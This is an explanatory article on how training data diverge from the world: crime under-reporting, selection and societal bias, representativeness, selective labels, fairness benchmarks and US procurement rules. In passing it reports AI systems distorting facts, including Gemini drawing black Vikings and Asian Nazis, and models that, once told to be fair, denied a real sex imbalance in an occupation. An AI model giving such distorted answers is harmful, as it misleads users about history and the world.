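# Bias and the gap between the world and its record in machine learning training data

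## From events in the world to rows in a dataset

Machine learning software derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. These examples, called training data, can be captioned photographs, patients' files, trillions of words of web text or a table of crimes, and nearly all of them began as somebody's record of something in the world. Records leave things out, count some things twice and get others wrong. When these errors lean in one direction, they don't cancel out, and the resulting systematic difference between the training data and the world at the time of recording is the gap. A model inherits this gap because training supplies no other information about what the world is like.

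In the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) call the stage at which people reduce the state of the world to rows, columns and values "measurement". They consider the term misleading because it suggests a neutral instrument, when the work is full of subjective decisions. Most of those decisions had nothing to do with machine learning. Ntoutsi, Fafalios and colleagues (2020) observe in *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* that many large datasets are by-products of activities with other goals. For example, a police force logs burglaries to investigate them, and an insurer logs them to settle claims.

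### What a model learns and what a test measures

A model learns frequencies and associations from its training data. If most training emails that contain the word "lottery" are junk, a spam filter will learn to treat the word as a sign of junk. In this kind of learning, each example has a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give (here "junk" or "not junk"). A language model needs no separate labels because it learns by predicting the next word of a text, and the text already contains that word.

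A learning algorithm picks up patterns regardless of where they came from. Barocas and colleagues contrast the link between smoking and cancer, which people want a model to learn, with the notion that girls like pink and boys like blue, which they may well not want it to learn. The algorithm has no general way to distinguish the two, or to distinguish a pattern in burglary from a pattern in who calls the police.

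*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes the standard way to test a model on held-out data. Developers split the dataset and build the model on one part, though they may reserve a slice of that part, the validation data, to compare versions. They leave the rest, the test data, untouched until the model is final, so that the score shows how the model performs on rows that weren't used to build it. This guards well against a model that has merely memorised its examples. But the test rows went through the same recording process as the training rows, so whatever that process left out is missing from both.

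### One burglary on its way into a dataset

Suppose somebody breaks into a house and takes a bicycle. The theft can't be recorded until someone notices it, and an owner who is away for the winter may not. Automatic detection is uneven too. Barocas and colleagues give the example of Street Bump, a phone app that the city of Boston used to gather data on potholes from the phones' sensors. The researcher Kate Crawford pointed out that the data reflected smartphone ownership, which was higher in the wealthier parts of the city.

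Next, someone has to tell the police. The United States runs a national survey that asks people about the crimes they have suffered, whether or not the police heard of them. Using this survey, *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates that 40.7% of burglaries, 75.0% of motor vehicle thefts and 25.4% of other household thefts were reported to the police in 2024. Victims may not report a crime because they fear reprisal, do not want to get the offender into trouble, think the police would not or could not help, or consider it too trivial. The survey itself does not cover businesses, homeless people, people in institutions or children under 12 (Remrey and Tinney, 2026, *The Nation’s Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024*), so it misses burglaries of shops.

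An officer then has to record the report as a crime. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) treats this as a separate step from the victim's call, and cites Kensington to show that crimes against different social groups can go missing from the data at different steps. Middle-class residents there tend to complain, and the police tend to accept their complaints. The police more often reject reports from the white working class, while racially mixed communities are less willing to report crimes. The paper's own model combines the two steps because local police forces almost never supply the information needed to separate them.

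*How effectively do the police record crime?*, by the official police inspectorate HMICFRS, estimates that forces in England and Wales recorded 94.8% of the reported crimes they should have in 2023–25, up from 80.5% in 2014. About 285,000 reported crimes a year still went unrecorded, and individual forces' recording rates ranged from 86.4% to 98.1%. About 2.3% of the crimes that were recorded should not have been, some of them because staff had entered them just in case. If the American reporting figures are any guide to Britain, far more burglaries are now missing from police records because nobody reported them than because the police failed to record a report.

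Records can still lack detail. HMICFRS found that police forces recorded victims' age and sex well but rarely their sexual orientation or any disability. If the disability field is blank, nobody can later check whether a dataset under-counts disabled victims. Digitising can lose whole documents. The Allen Institute for AI collected 238 million PDF files for an open language model. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the institute discarded any document in which its text-extraction software failed on more than one page in 250.

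Collection and filtering come next, and for language models this stage removes the most material. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It removed spam, adult sites, very short and very long pages, and pages with too many symbols or too much repetition, and it kept only English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates reduced the number to 9.7 billion, so a text copied by thousands of sites now counted roughly as much as one posted once. The team then changed the proportions of different kinds of text, raising computer code from about 1.5% of the pool to 6.9% of the final mixture. To choose the mixture, it trained many small models on different blends and estimated which blend would do best on a set of test tasks. This is sensible engineering for building a capable model, but the team wasn't trying to make the data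 resemble the web, let alone the world.

Somebody also has to attach a label, and when this happens varies. In police data, an officer does it early, when deciding whether a broken door was burglary, criminal damage or no crime at all. This decision can be badly wrong. HMICFRS found that English and Welsh forces had recorded only 51.9% of the crimes that they had closed as "antisocial behaviour personal". In other datasets, paid annotators add the labels long afterwards. Even a correctly applied label may name the wrong thing, as when "arrested" is used in place of "committed a crime".

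### Two districts with the same number of burglaries

An invented example shows how such losses affect a model. Districts A and B each have 100 burglaries a year. Residents report 80% of them in A and 40% in B. The police record every report, and no records are lost afterwards.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Burglaries that happen | 100 | 100 |
| Share that residents report | 80% | 40% |
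| Burglaries in the record | 80 | 40 |
| True share of all burglaries | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share of the record | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A model trained on this record will predict that two thirds of burglaries happen in A. A held-out test will give the same figure, because two thirds of the test rows also come from A. The model correctly predicts A's share of recorded burglaries but not its share of actual burglaries. A police chief who used the forecast to divide twelve patrols would send eight to A and four to B, although the two districts need the same number.

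The distortion comes from the ratio between the two districts' reporting rates, not from low reporting alone. If residents of both districts reported 60% of burglaries, the record would show 60 in each, and the shares would be right even though 80 of the 200 burglaries were missing. Rates of 40% and 20% would distort the shares exactly as much as 80% and 40%. Researchers can miss this effect by assuming a single reporting rate, which lowers the counts without changing the shares. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which uses crime data from Baltimore, lists among its limitations that it treats the crimes in the database as all the crimes that happened, "which is untrue", and that it applies one reporting probability to every neighbourhood.

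Crime records in real cities can be more misleading than those in the example. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) used a 2014 survey of about 10,000 residents of Bogotá. The share of victims who had gone to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across districts. In Usaquén, 18% of people had been victims of a crime within half a year, and 13% of the victims reported it. In Usme, the figures were 9% and 33%. That is about 23 reporting victims per 1,000 residents in Usaquén and about 30 in Usme, so police records would rank Usme as more dangerous even though its residents had been victims half as often. The researchers then simulated crimes and reports at the survey's rates and trained a forecasting model on the reported crimes alone. On average, the model predicted only a fifth as many crime hot spots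 in Usaquén as the district had in the simulation.

An analyst could not discover the problem from the counts alone. The record would also show 80 burglaries in A and 40 in B if A had 160, B had 80, and residents of both reported half. Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026) point out in *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* that administrative records alone cannot show whether an area with few recorded crimes has less crime or different reporting. Their method searches 1.8 million crime records from Mexico City for areas whose reporting pattern differs from that of similar areas. They explicitly present the results as places to investigate, not as proof of under-reporting. Proving under-reporting requires a source outside the record, such as a survey of victims.

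### Three distributions and a distance

Some notation makes the example easier to reuse. A distribution, in the simple case needed here, is a list of categories with the share that falls into each. Three of them need to be kept apart:

- *W* is the distribution in the world at the time of recording. In the example, *W*(A) = 1/2 and *W*(B) = 1/2.
- *T* is the distribution in the training data. Here *T*(A) = 2/3 and *T*(B) = 1/3.
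- *U* is the distribution in the data that the model meets in use. It may match *W*, or *T*, or neither.

The gap is the difference between *W* and *T*. Distribution shift, a much more familiar worry in machine learning, is the difference between *T* and *U*.

A common way to put a number on such differences is the total variation distance. For two categories, take the difference between the shares in each category, ignore the signs, add the two differences and halve the sum:

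TV(*W*, *T*) = ½ ( |*W*(A) − *T*(A)| + |*W*(B) − *T*(B)| )

Because the shares in each distribution add up to one, whatever A gains B must lose, and the formula reduces to the difference for a single category, here |1/2 − 2/3| = 1/6. This means that 20 of the 120 recorded burglaries would have to move from A to B to make the shares correct. The distance is 0 when two distributions agree and 1 when they do not overlap. It compares only shares, so it does not count the 80 burglaries that never reached the police.

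With these symbols the weakness of the held-out test becomes exact. Training looks for the model with the smallest average error under *T*, and the test estimates the average error under *T* again; *W* enters neither calculation. Let the model state a probability *q* that a burglary took place in A, and let its error be (1 − *q*)² when it did and *q*² when it did not. The average error on the test data is then

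⅔ (1 − *q*)² + ⅓ *q*²

which is smallest at *q* = 2/3, where it equals about 0.22. A model that gave the true answer, *q* = 1/2, would score 0.25 and look worse. Measured on all 200 burglaries, the order reverses: the true answer still scores 0.25 and the favourite of the test scores about 0.28.

### Forms of the gap, and the word "bias"

The gap takes three main forms. Selection bias distorts a dataset when some people or events are more likely than others to enter it, as burglaries in district A are. Reporting bias is a difference between how often something happens and how often people mention it, which is why news archives contain many more reports of plane crashes than of safe landings. Third, a recorded label may be a proxy, meaning it stands in for what one wants to know, as arrests do for crime.

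These categories overlap. An unreported burglary could be called reporting bias, but it counts here as selection because the example concerns which events reach the police table. The distinction is useful when someone tries to fix a model. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector often misses women's smiles. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague whose model rates women as less suitable for jobs copies her and collects more records of women, but his model does not improve, because its labels are ratings by human assessors and more of the same ratings only repeat the assessors' judgment.

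Statisticians, machine learning researchers and the public use the word "bias" differently. To a statistician, an estimate is biased if its average differs from the true value. Machine learning researchers, as Ntoutsi and colleagues note, also use the word for the assumptions that any model needs to generalise. In public debate it usually means a disparity between social groups that people find objectionable. Barocas and colleagues illustrate the statistical and public senses with Amazon. If the company's delivery estimates were always a few hours too early, they would be statistically biased, but few people would call them unjust. An investigation in 2016 found that in many US cities white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. This disparity is bias in the public's sense, and it could have arisen even if all of Amazon's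 data were accurate.

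## Inaccurate data and accurate data about an unequal world

Better data collection can correct errors in a record, but it would not remove an inequality like the one in Amazon's delivery areas. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, call these two problems statistical bias and societal bias. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the sample that trains a model and the world as it currently is, caused by unrepresentative sampling or measurement errors. Societal bias is a mismatch between the world as it is and the world as it could or should be. Data with societal bias may be representative and accurate but record a social arrangement that people find objectionable.

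In the notation of the burglary example, statistical bias is the gap between the world, *W*, and the training data, *T*. Defining societal bias requires another distribution, *V*, for the world that someone would want. *W* is hard to observe, but a better survey gets closer to it. People have to choose *V* and defend their choice because no survey can find it, and two people with the same perfect data can still disagree about it.

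Lending data can be inaccurate, and they can also accurately record an unequal world. A bank observes repayment only among the people it lent to, so its data do not show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Credit files have also tended to leave out informal loans, which immigrant communities historically used more, so they understate how reliably some people repay. These omissions are statistical biases. Even if every loan and repayment were recorded, people whose parents could not build up savings might still default more often after losing a job, and a lender that followed the data would charge them more. The data would be accurate, but they could not show whether the higher price is fair.

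People sometimes make a record less complete on purpose. Bankruptcies drop off an American credit report after seven or ten years, depending on the type. Mitchell and colleagues attribute this to a view about how a person ought to be judged, which has little to do with accuracy. The rule moves *T* away from *W* to bring it closer to *V*.

Suresh and Guttag use the term "historical bias" to mean much the same thing as societal bias. It arises when the world as it is or was leads a model to produce unwanted outcomes, and it can arise even with perfect sampling and measurement. The name is slightly misleading, because even new data, such as a flawless census taken today, could have historical bias.

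Correcting a statistical bias can reveal an inequality that the faulty data hid. In another invented example, district C is poor and has 120 burglaries a year, of which residents report 40%. District D is rich and has 60, of which residents report 80%. The police table shows 48 burglaries in each, so a reader might think the data is fair. A victim survey that corrected for unreported burglaries would show that two thirds of all the burglaries happen in C and one third in D.

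### A perfect record of crime

Mitchell and colleagues test the distinction by imagining that someone could measure crime perfectly. They conclude that the data would be free of bias in the statistical sense but not in the normative sense, because crime rates reflect societal bias, "including how crime is defined".

Even accurate crime data depends on how the law defines crime. Suppose a worker who takes £50 from the till commits a crime, but an employer who withholds £50 of wages faces only a civil dispute. A perfect record of crime would then include every theft from a till and no cases of withheld pay. A model trained on it would rate workers as more criminal than employers, and under that law it would be right. Suresh and Guttag, who consider the same hypothetical, add that even where nobody disputes the definition, a perfect measure could still reflect the history that led to more crime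 in poorer neighbourhoods.

Whether accurate data have societal bias depends partly on how someone uses them. Under the definition that Mitchell and colleagues use, data have this bias only if the social structures in them run counter to the decision-maker's goals once a policy encodes them. Suppose district C really has twice as many burglaries as D. A council that distributes free locks has no reason to correct the figures, because C's residents need twice as much help with locks and insurance, and a model that hid the difference would harm them. A court that used the same figures to set higher bail for defendants from C would penalize them for where they live.

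The two biases overlap in arrest records. Suppose two groups commit 100 offences each, and a racist police force makes arrests for 40 of the offences in one group and 20 in the other. Used as a measure of crime, the arrest table wrongly shows one group offending twice as much as the other, which is a statistical bias. The table is also an accurate record of what the police did, and their conduct is the objectionable social structure. Better data on offending would correct a model of crime but would not undo the arrests or restore the jobs that people lost because of them.

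### Which world a model should match

If *W* and *V* differ, a developer who has removed every statistical bias still has to decide which of them the model should follow. One answer is the world as it is. The argument runs:

1. People use models to find out what is true and to act on it.
2. An answer gives them true beliefs only if it matches the world as it is.
3. Users usually cannot see that a developer has adjusted an answer, so they cannot undo the adjustment.
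4. Developers should therefore leave the world as it is in the answers, however unequal it may be.

The argument that a model should describe the world accurately, even where the world is unequal, is persuasive for a question such as "What share of chief executives are women?" An accurate answer also helps people who want the share to change, since they can't campaign about an inequality that a model hides by rounding the figure up to half. The argument's weak premise is that a model's output is a claim about the world. People also ask models to write stories, draw pictures and rank job applicants, and a drawing of one chief executive is not a claim about how many of them are women. Nor does the argument defend a model that merely repeats its training data. A forecast that places two thirds of burglaries in district A, where only half of them happen, is also inaccurate.

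The opposing argument starts from effects:

1. Some present inequalities result from past injustice.
2. A model's output influences what people regard as normal, and whom they hire, lend to or arrest.
3. Output that copies an unjust inequality therefore helps to keep it going.
4. Developers who can avoid this without doing greater harm should do so.

Suresh and Guttag make much of the case for the second premise. They describe machine learning as a cycle in which decisions made with a model change the world that the next dataset records. They also separate harms that withhold a resource, such as a loan, from harms that demean a group, such as a stereotype in search results. Their example is an image search for "CEO". In 2018 women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies. Suresh and Guttag leave the percentage of women that the search should show to a variety of people, including those the results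 affect, who would weigh the possible harms. They accept that the decision may depart from a perfect reflection of the world. Google had by then raised the proportion of women in its results.

The argument for adjusting accurate data is stronger in some cases than in others. A refused loan changes somebody's life directly, while the effect of a page of search results on who becomes a chief executive is far harder to establish. Somebody also has to choose what share of the executives shown should be women, such as half or the share of women among business graduates. And a page of female executives may encourage a schoolgirl but also lead a legislator to conclude that the problem has gone away, which would work against the purpose of the adjustment.

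A third position is that the world a model should reflect depends on the request. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) sort the tests that researchers use to measure bias in language models into three kinds. Descriptive tests concern the world as it is, and normative tests concern what should happen. What they call correlation tests, such as having a model complete "The woman worked as", don't specify either. If requests divide in the same way, the first argument is right about descriptive requests and the second has a place among the others. This seems the most defensible of the three positions, but it doesn't settle whose values should guide the answer to a normative request, or how a model should handle open-ended requests, which are where the first two positions conflict. More than half of the 37 fairness benchmarks that Wang and colleagues reviewed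 were correlation tests.

### A doctor and a Viking

Suppose a user asks an image generator for "a doctor". The request doesn't specify the doctor's sex, but the picture will usually have to show it. Suppose also that women are 35% of doctors in the user's country and 45% of doctors worldwide (these figures are invented).

| What the generator follows | Women in 100 pictures | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
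| The national workforce | 35 | The system has to know the country, and it repeats any barriers that kept women out |
| The world's workforce | 45 | The mix may resemble no actual country |
| Equal shares | 50 | For race, "equal" depends on how finely one divides people into groups |
| The user's context | Varies | The system has to guess from the language or from earlier messages |

All four targets apply to a large set of pictures. A single picture cannot be 35% female, so even a developer who wants to match the world must decide whether the generator should vary its doctors in proportion or always draw the most common kind. Always drawing the most common kind would produce no women in 100 pictures, which is further from the national workforce than an equal split.

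None of the 100 pictures would be false, because a doctor of either sex could be working somewhere today. When a request leaves a detail like this open, Wang and colleagues favour letting the user choose. Google Translate has done this with the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", whose pronoun has no gender, by offering both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". This works well for two translations but less well for a picture, which also has to show the doctor's age, race and clothes.

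A request about a historical group is different because the group's makeup is a historical fact. *FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in February 2024, users found that the image generator in Gemini, Google's AI model, drew black Vikings and Asian Nazis when nobody had asked for them. The major media covered it, and Google suspended the service. Variety does no harm in pictures of present-day doctors, but here it misstates history. It also defeats the purpose of the second argument, since a racially mixed picture of Nazis makes a regime that persecuted people for their race look as if it had welcomed everyone.

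Critics with very different politics agreed that such pictures were wrong but explained them differently. The US executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) describes, without naming Gemini, a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. It attributes this to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. Wang and colleagues attribute the Gemini pictures to a tendency to treat every distinction between groups as unfair. They discuss the pictures alongside a Claude model's answer that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women, and Gemini's suggestion of Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China.

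### Whether models can tell the questions apart

If the right answer depends on the request, a model has to identify the kind of request. Wang and colleagues built eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions to test part of this ability. Half the questions in each set call for distinguishing between two groups, and half call for treating them alike. Four sets are descriptive and include a question about whether a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews, which US law allows. The other four are normative and include a question about who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.

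The researchers compute two scores. Let *c* be the number of questions, out of the 1,000 that call for a distinction, on which a model picks the right group. Let *w* be the number of questions in the other half on which it singles out a group without reason. Then

difference awareness = *c* / 1,000

contextual awareness = *c* / (*c* + *w*)

A model that treats everyone alike scores 0 for difference awareness. A model that always distinguishes between groups, and picks the right group whenever there is one, scores 1 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness. A good model therefore needs to score well on both.

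Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness benchmarks but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new scores, where random guessing would get a third. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. When the researchers added instructions to avoid bias, which developers use as an easy fix, difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Some models got facts wrong that they had previously gotten right. For example, a model would correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then answer that neither sex was after being told to be fair.

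The descriptive half of this evidence is stronger than the normative half, because anyone can check an occupation's make-up against labour statistics. In one normative set, the correct answers assume that more effort should be made to raise the number of Black Americans in occupations where they are underrepresented, and an opponent of affirmative action would mark those answers wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, invite users to choose the sets that fit their own values, and advise against averaging across sets.

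Newer models still have this difficulty. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Kimi-K2.6, on the four normative question sets. They suspect that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. To test this, they asked each model whether the situation called for a distinction before asking for its answer. This two-step method gave the best difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set.

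That result should be interpreted with care, because difference awareness leaves out the questions on which groups should be treated alike. In the first step, Llama-3-8B judged that at least 98.9% of the questions in every set called for a distinction between groups, when only half did. GPT-5.6-Luna's share ranged from 10.6% in one set to 96.7% in another. On two of the four sets, giving models the correct answer to the first step barely changed their final answers. Asking in two steps evidently makes models more willing to distinguish between groups, but it has not enabled them to tell when they should.

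Huang and colleagues approached the same problem with 19 US statistics, such as unemployment and life expectancy, and wrote two kinds of question about each. Objective questions ask which sex or race has the highest or lowest rate. Subjective questions describe individuals. In one, a supermarket guard has to judge which of four people is least likely to have been involved in a shoplifting incident. Huang and colleagues want the model to choose at random in these cases, since a group's rate is weak evidence about a particular shopper.

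Six language models from 2024 or earlier answered 84% to 97% of the objective questions about sex correctly, but only 40% to 55% of those about race. On the subjective questions, all six scored above 97 out of 100 for fairness. But when the prompt first stated which race had the highest or lowest rate, they chose a member of that race more often than chance. Four image generators scored between 36 and 44 for factual accuracy, but the test suited them poorly because it asked for a portrait of a person "representing" the highest or lowest rate, and portraits don't convey statistics well.

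The paper also proves a trade-off between accuracy and evenness. Let *a* be the share of correct answers to questions with *k* options. Let evenness be the entropy of the answers, a measure of spread, scaled to be 1 when every option comes up equally often and 0 when the same option always does. Evenness can then be at most

− [ *a* log *a* + (1 − *a*) log( (1 − *a*) / (*k* − 1) ) ] / log *k*

A model reaches this maximum when it spreads its wrong answers equally over the wrong options. With two options, a model that is always right has an evenness of 0, one that is right 90% of the time can reach 0.47, and one that is right half the time can reach 1. The proof concerns answers to the same question, so it does not rule out a model that is accurate about groups and even-handed about individuals. The language models came close to being both when the groups were men and women.

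One of the 19 facts, the crime rate, again mixes the two biases. Huang and colleagues take it from FBI figures and define it as reported crimes relative to population. A model that reproduces the official ranking gets the highest factuality score, although that ranking describes the police record and may differ from a ranking of actual offending.

The most direct test is to ask a model, about the same case, who is likely to succeed and, separately, who should. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* with 697 scenarios about two people with identical qualifications but different demographic profiles. In one scenario, two technicians who differ only in race compete for an interview. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the white candidate would get it, citing documented discrimination, but chose the other candidate when told to select who should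 get it. GPT-5.5 treated the two as equal both times.

Bhargava and colleagues score this by taking the share of scenarios in which a model treats both people equally when it decides and subtracting the share in which it does so when it predicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6 +0.52, while GPT-5.5 scored −0.14. Part of GPT-5.5's result came from an instruction in some scenarios to select one person, and it scored +0.02 without that instruction. Removing a single word such as "should" or "likely" from a simplified version of the prompts moved a model's average by up to 0.46. When forced to choose between identical candidates, all six models in the study favoured the one listed first. The score also credits any prediction that differs between the two people, whether or not it is correct. The results are good evidence that models differ in how they respond to the two questions,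 but weak evidence about how any of them would treat real applicants.

### The US government's procurement rules

The executive order that mentions the altered Vikings is one official answer to which world a model should match. President Trump signed it on 23 July 2025. It covers language models that federal agencies buy and says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. Agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", a model must not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the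 user asks for them or can readily see them.

For factual requests, this is the first position, the world as it is. The exception for judgments that a user requests leaves some room for the third position. The order rejects a common way of acting on the second, since its definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". The definition also covers discrimination by race or sex, suppression of facts about either, and incorporation of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

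The guidance that followed deals mainly with documentation. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Office of Management and Budget, 2025), a memo of 11 December 2025, requires agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and its risks, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. For some uses, an agency may also ask for the standing instructions that steer the model or for the results of bias tests, such as those using pairs of matching prompts on political topics. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the guidance to them too. It expires after two years unless the Office extends it.

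On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates for both principles, which they may adapt to the risk of each purchase. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the covering memo calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, had meanwhile softened its own contract clause after industry objected. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared from the clause, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately. The government keeps the right to test models for bias, truthfulness and unsolicited ideological content, and to suspend their use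 at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October, but an upcoming formal rulemaking could still change it.

The rules are clearest about cases like Gemini's Vikings, where the test is historical accuracy. They are less clear about Claude Opus 4.6's prediction for the two technicians. A buyer could regard an answer that cites documented discrimination as truthful reporting or as incorporating a concept on the order's list, and neither the order nor the memo explains how to tell which it is. For the picture of a doctor, the order does not state which workforce, if any, is the baseline for judging whether representation has been manipulated. The memo extends its documentation requirements to image generators only "where practicable".

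## What it means for data to be representative

If a model is to match the world as it is, the usual demand is that its training data be "representative", but people use this word for at least three properties. A dataset may have the same proportions as a population. It may have enough cases from every group for a model to learn about each one. Or it may cover every situation in which people will use the model. A dataset can have one of these properties and lack the others.

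### Proportions, group sizes and situations

Suppose a hospital builds a model from the records of 1,000 adults aged 18 to 60. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of pregnant people, who might make up 5% of such a population. A proportional sample would include 50 of them. If the hospital estimates how often a drug causes nausea, and the true rate is about half, the typical sampling error is 1.6 percentage points for the 950 other patients and 7 points for the 50 pregnant ones. Very few of the 50 will be over 40, so the records contain almost nothing about older pregnant patients.

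Suresh and Guttag point out that a sample with no selection bias can still produce a less reliable model for a group that makes up 5% of the population. Training can add to the problem because it minimises the average error, to which a small group contributes little. If pregnant patients were that 5%, a model that was wrong about all of them and right about everyone else would still be 95% accurate.

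The hospital could instead collect records from 500 pregnant patients and 500 others. It would then have enough cases of both, but the dataset would no longer show how common pregnancy is. Equal numbers also become impractical as the number of categories grows. Nine racial categories, two sexes and three age bands make 54 combinations, which leaves fewer than 19 of the 1,000 patients for each.

Neither sample is guaranteed to cover the situations in which doctors will use the model. All 1,000 patients might live in one city and have been scanned on one brand of machine. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) cites a review of clinical models trained on American patients. It found that 71% of the studies included patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, while 34 states supplied no patients. Similarly, about 45% of the images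 in ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs, came from the United States, which matters when people use models trained on them elsewhere.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also measured what a developer loses by choosing variety over proportions. They used census survey data on 195,665 Californian workers to train models that predict income. They trained one model on a proportional sample of about 31,000 people, and another on a sample of the same size that favoured people who differed most from their nearest neighbours in the data.

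The proportional sample worked almost as well as a training set five times its size, with an average squared error of 0.7915 against 0.7912. The varied sample did about 5% worse, at 0.8321, but the resulting predictions depended less on race. On a measure of how far predictions differ between White and Native American workers with the same actual income, it scored 0.0010, against 0.0017 for the proportional sample. Native Americans were only 0.9% of the workers. The measure compares predictions for the two groups, so it doesn't show that predictions for Native Americans became more accurate. Another method of sampling for variety reduced accuracy by only about 1% but narrowed the difference much less, to 0.0015.

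Which sample is better depends on how it will be used. An economist who wants California's average income needs a sample with the same proportions of each group as the state's population, or weights that restore those proportions. A developer whose model will make decisions about individuals has a reason to over-sample small groups.

### How the word acquired its meanings

Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the confusion to 1895, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a survey of part of a population could stand in for a full count. Some of his colleagues thought this dangerous. Kiaer promised an "approximate miniature" of the population. To get one, he could pick people by an arbitrary rule, such as the first letter of their surname, so that nobody's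 preferences affected the choice, or he could pick districts and households so that the sample matched the census on occupations and geography.

A report for the Institute endorsed both approaches in 1926. In 1934, Jerzy Neyman published an influential argument for random selection and applied the word "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample. Any one random sample can differ from the population by chance, but a statistician can calculate how large the error is likely to be. Random selection also helps with characteristics that nobody can check. Kiaer could compare the occupations in his sample with the census, but he had no such check for answers to questions that were not on the census.

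By 1979 the word "representative" had so many uses that the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller began a series of four papers to sort them out. They found people using it as praise without evidence, and to mean a sample free of selective forces, a miniature of the population, a typical or ideal case, or coverage of a population's variety. People also used it as a vague term that they then made precise by describing how the sampling was done, which was the only use Kruskal and Mosteller recommended.

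A "typical case" can be badly misleading. *Middletown*, a 1929 bestseller about Muncie, Indiana, was known as a portrait of ordinary America. Chasalow and Levy recount that Robert and Helen Lynd, who wrote it, chose the city partly because it had few Black or foreign-born residents, and then left Black residents' answers out of their results.

Machine learning researchers who call data representative most often mean that the data cover a variety of cases. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 140 papers that introduced datasets at two major conferences in 2021. At one conference, 61% of the papers appealed to coverage and 14% to matching proportions; at the other, the figures were 84% and 31%. Between 6% and 9% simply asserted that their data were representative. One of these papers, about questions whose answers change over time, described its Wikipedia sample as "representative of all the possible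 temporal-sensitive information". A reader who takes such a claim to be about proportions will expect them to match, which the dataset's makers probably never tried to ensure.

### Outcomes that exist only for some people

In some datasets, no sample could have the right proportions because an earlier decision determined which outcomes would happen. A bank sees repayments only from its own borrowers, and a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial without being held only if a judge releases the defendant. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because labels exist only for people whom an earlier decision selected. Medical records can have a similar problem. Suresh and Guttag observe that data on a condition may include only the patients whose doctors thought them ill enough for further screening.

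Selective labels are harder to deal with than unreported burglaries. Unreported burglaries still happened, so researchers can find them by surveying victims, but they can't observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan because the bank never made it.

Suppose that 200 people with few savings apply for loans. A loan officer interviews them all and lends to the 50 who have steady jobs, but doesn't record the jobs in the database. Of these borrowers, 45 repay, and 75 of the 150 refused applicants would have repaid.

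| | Applicants | Would repay | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a loan | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Refused | 150 | 75 | 50% |
| All | 200 | 120 | 60% |

The bank's records contain only the top row. A model trained on them would learn that 90% of people with few savings repay, when the true rate is 60%. It would also pass a held-out test, because the officer chose the people in the test data too. If the bank replaced the officer with the model and lent to all 200, it would have 80 defaults instead of the predicted 20. An officer with poor judgment could cause the opposite error by picking the worse risks, making the group look less reliable than it is. An officer who refused everyone with few savings would leave no repayment data on them.

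### Why size does not cure selection

The bank would get the same wrong answer from two million applicants if its officers kept choosing in the same way. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how much such data are worth. The paper begins with an agency asking him whether it is better to trust a survey of 5% of a population or an administrative dataset covering 80% of it.

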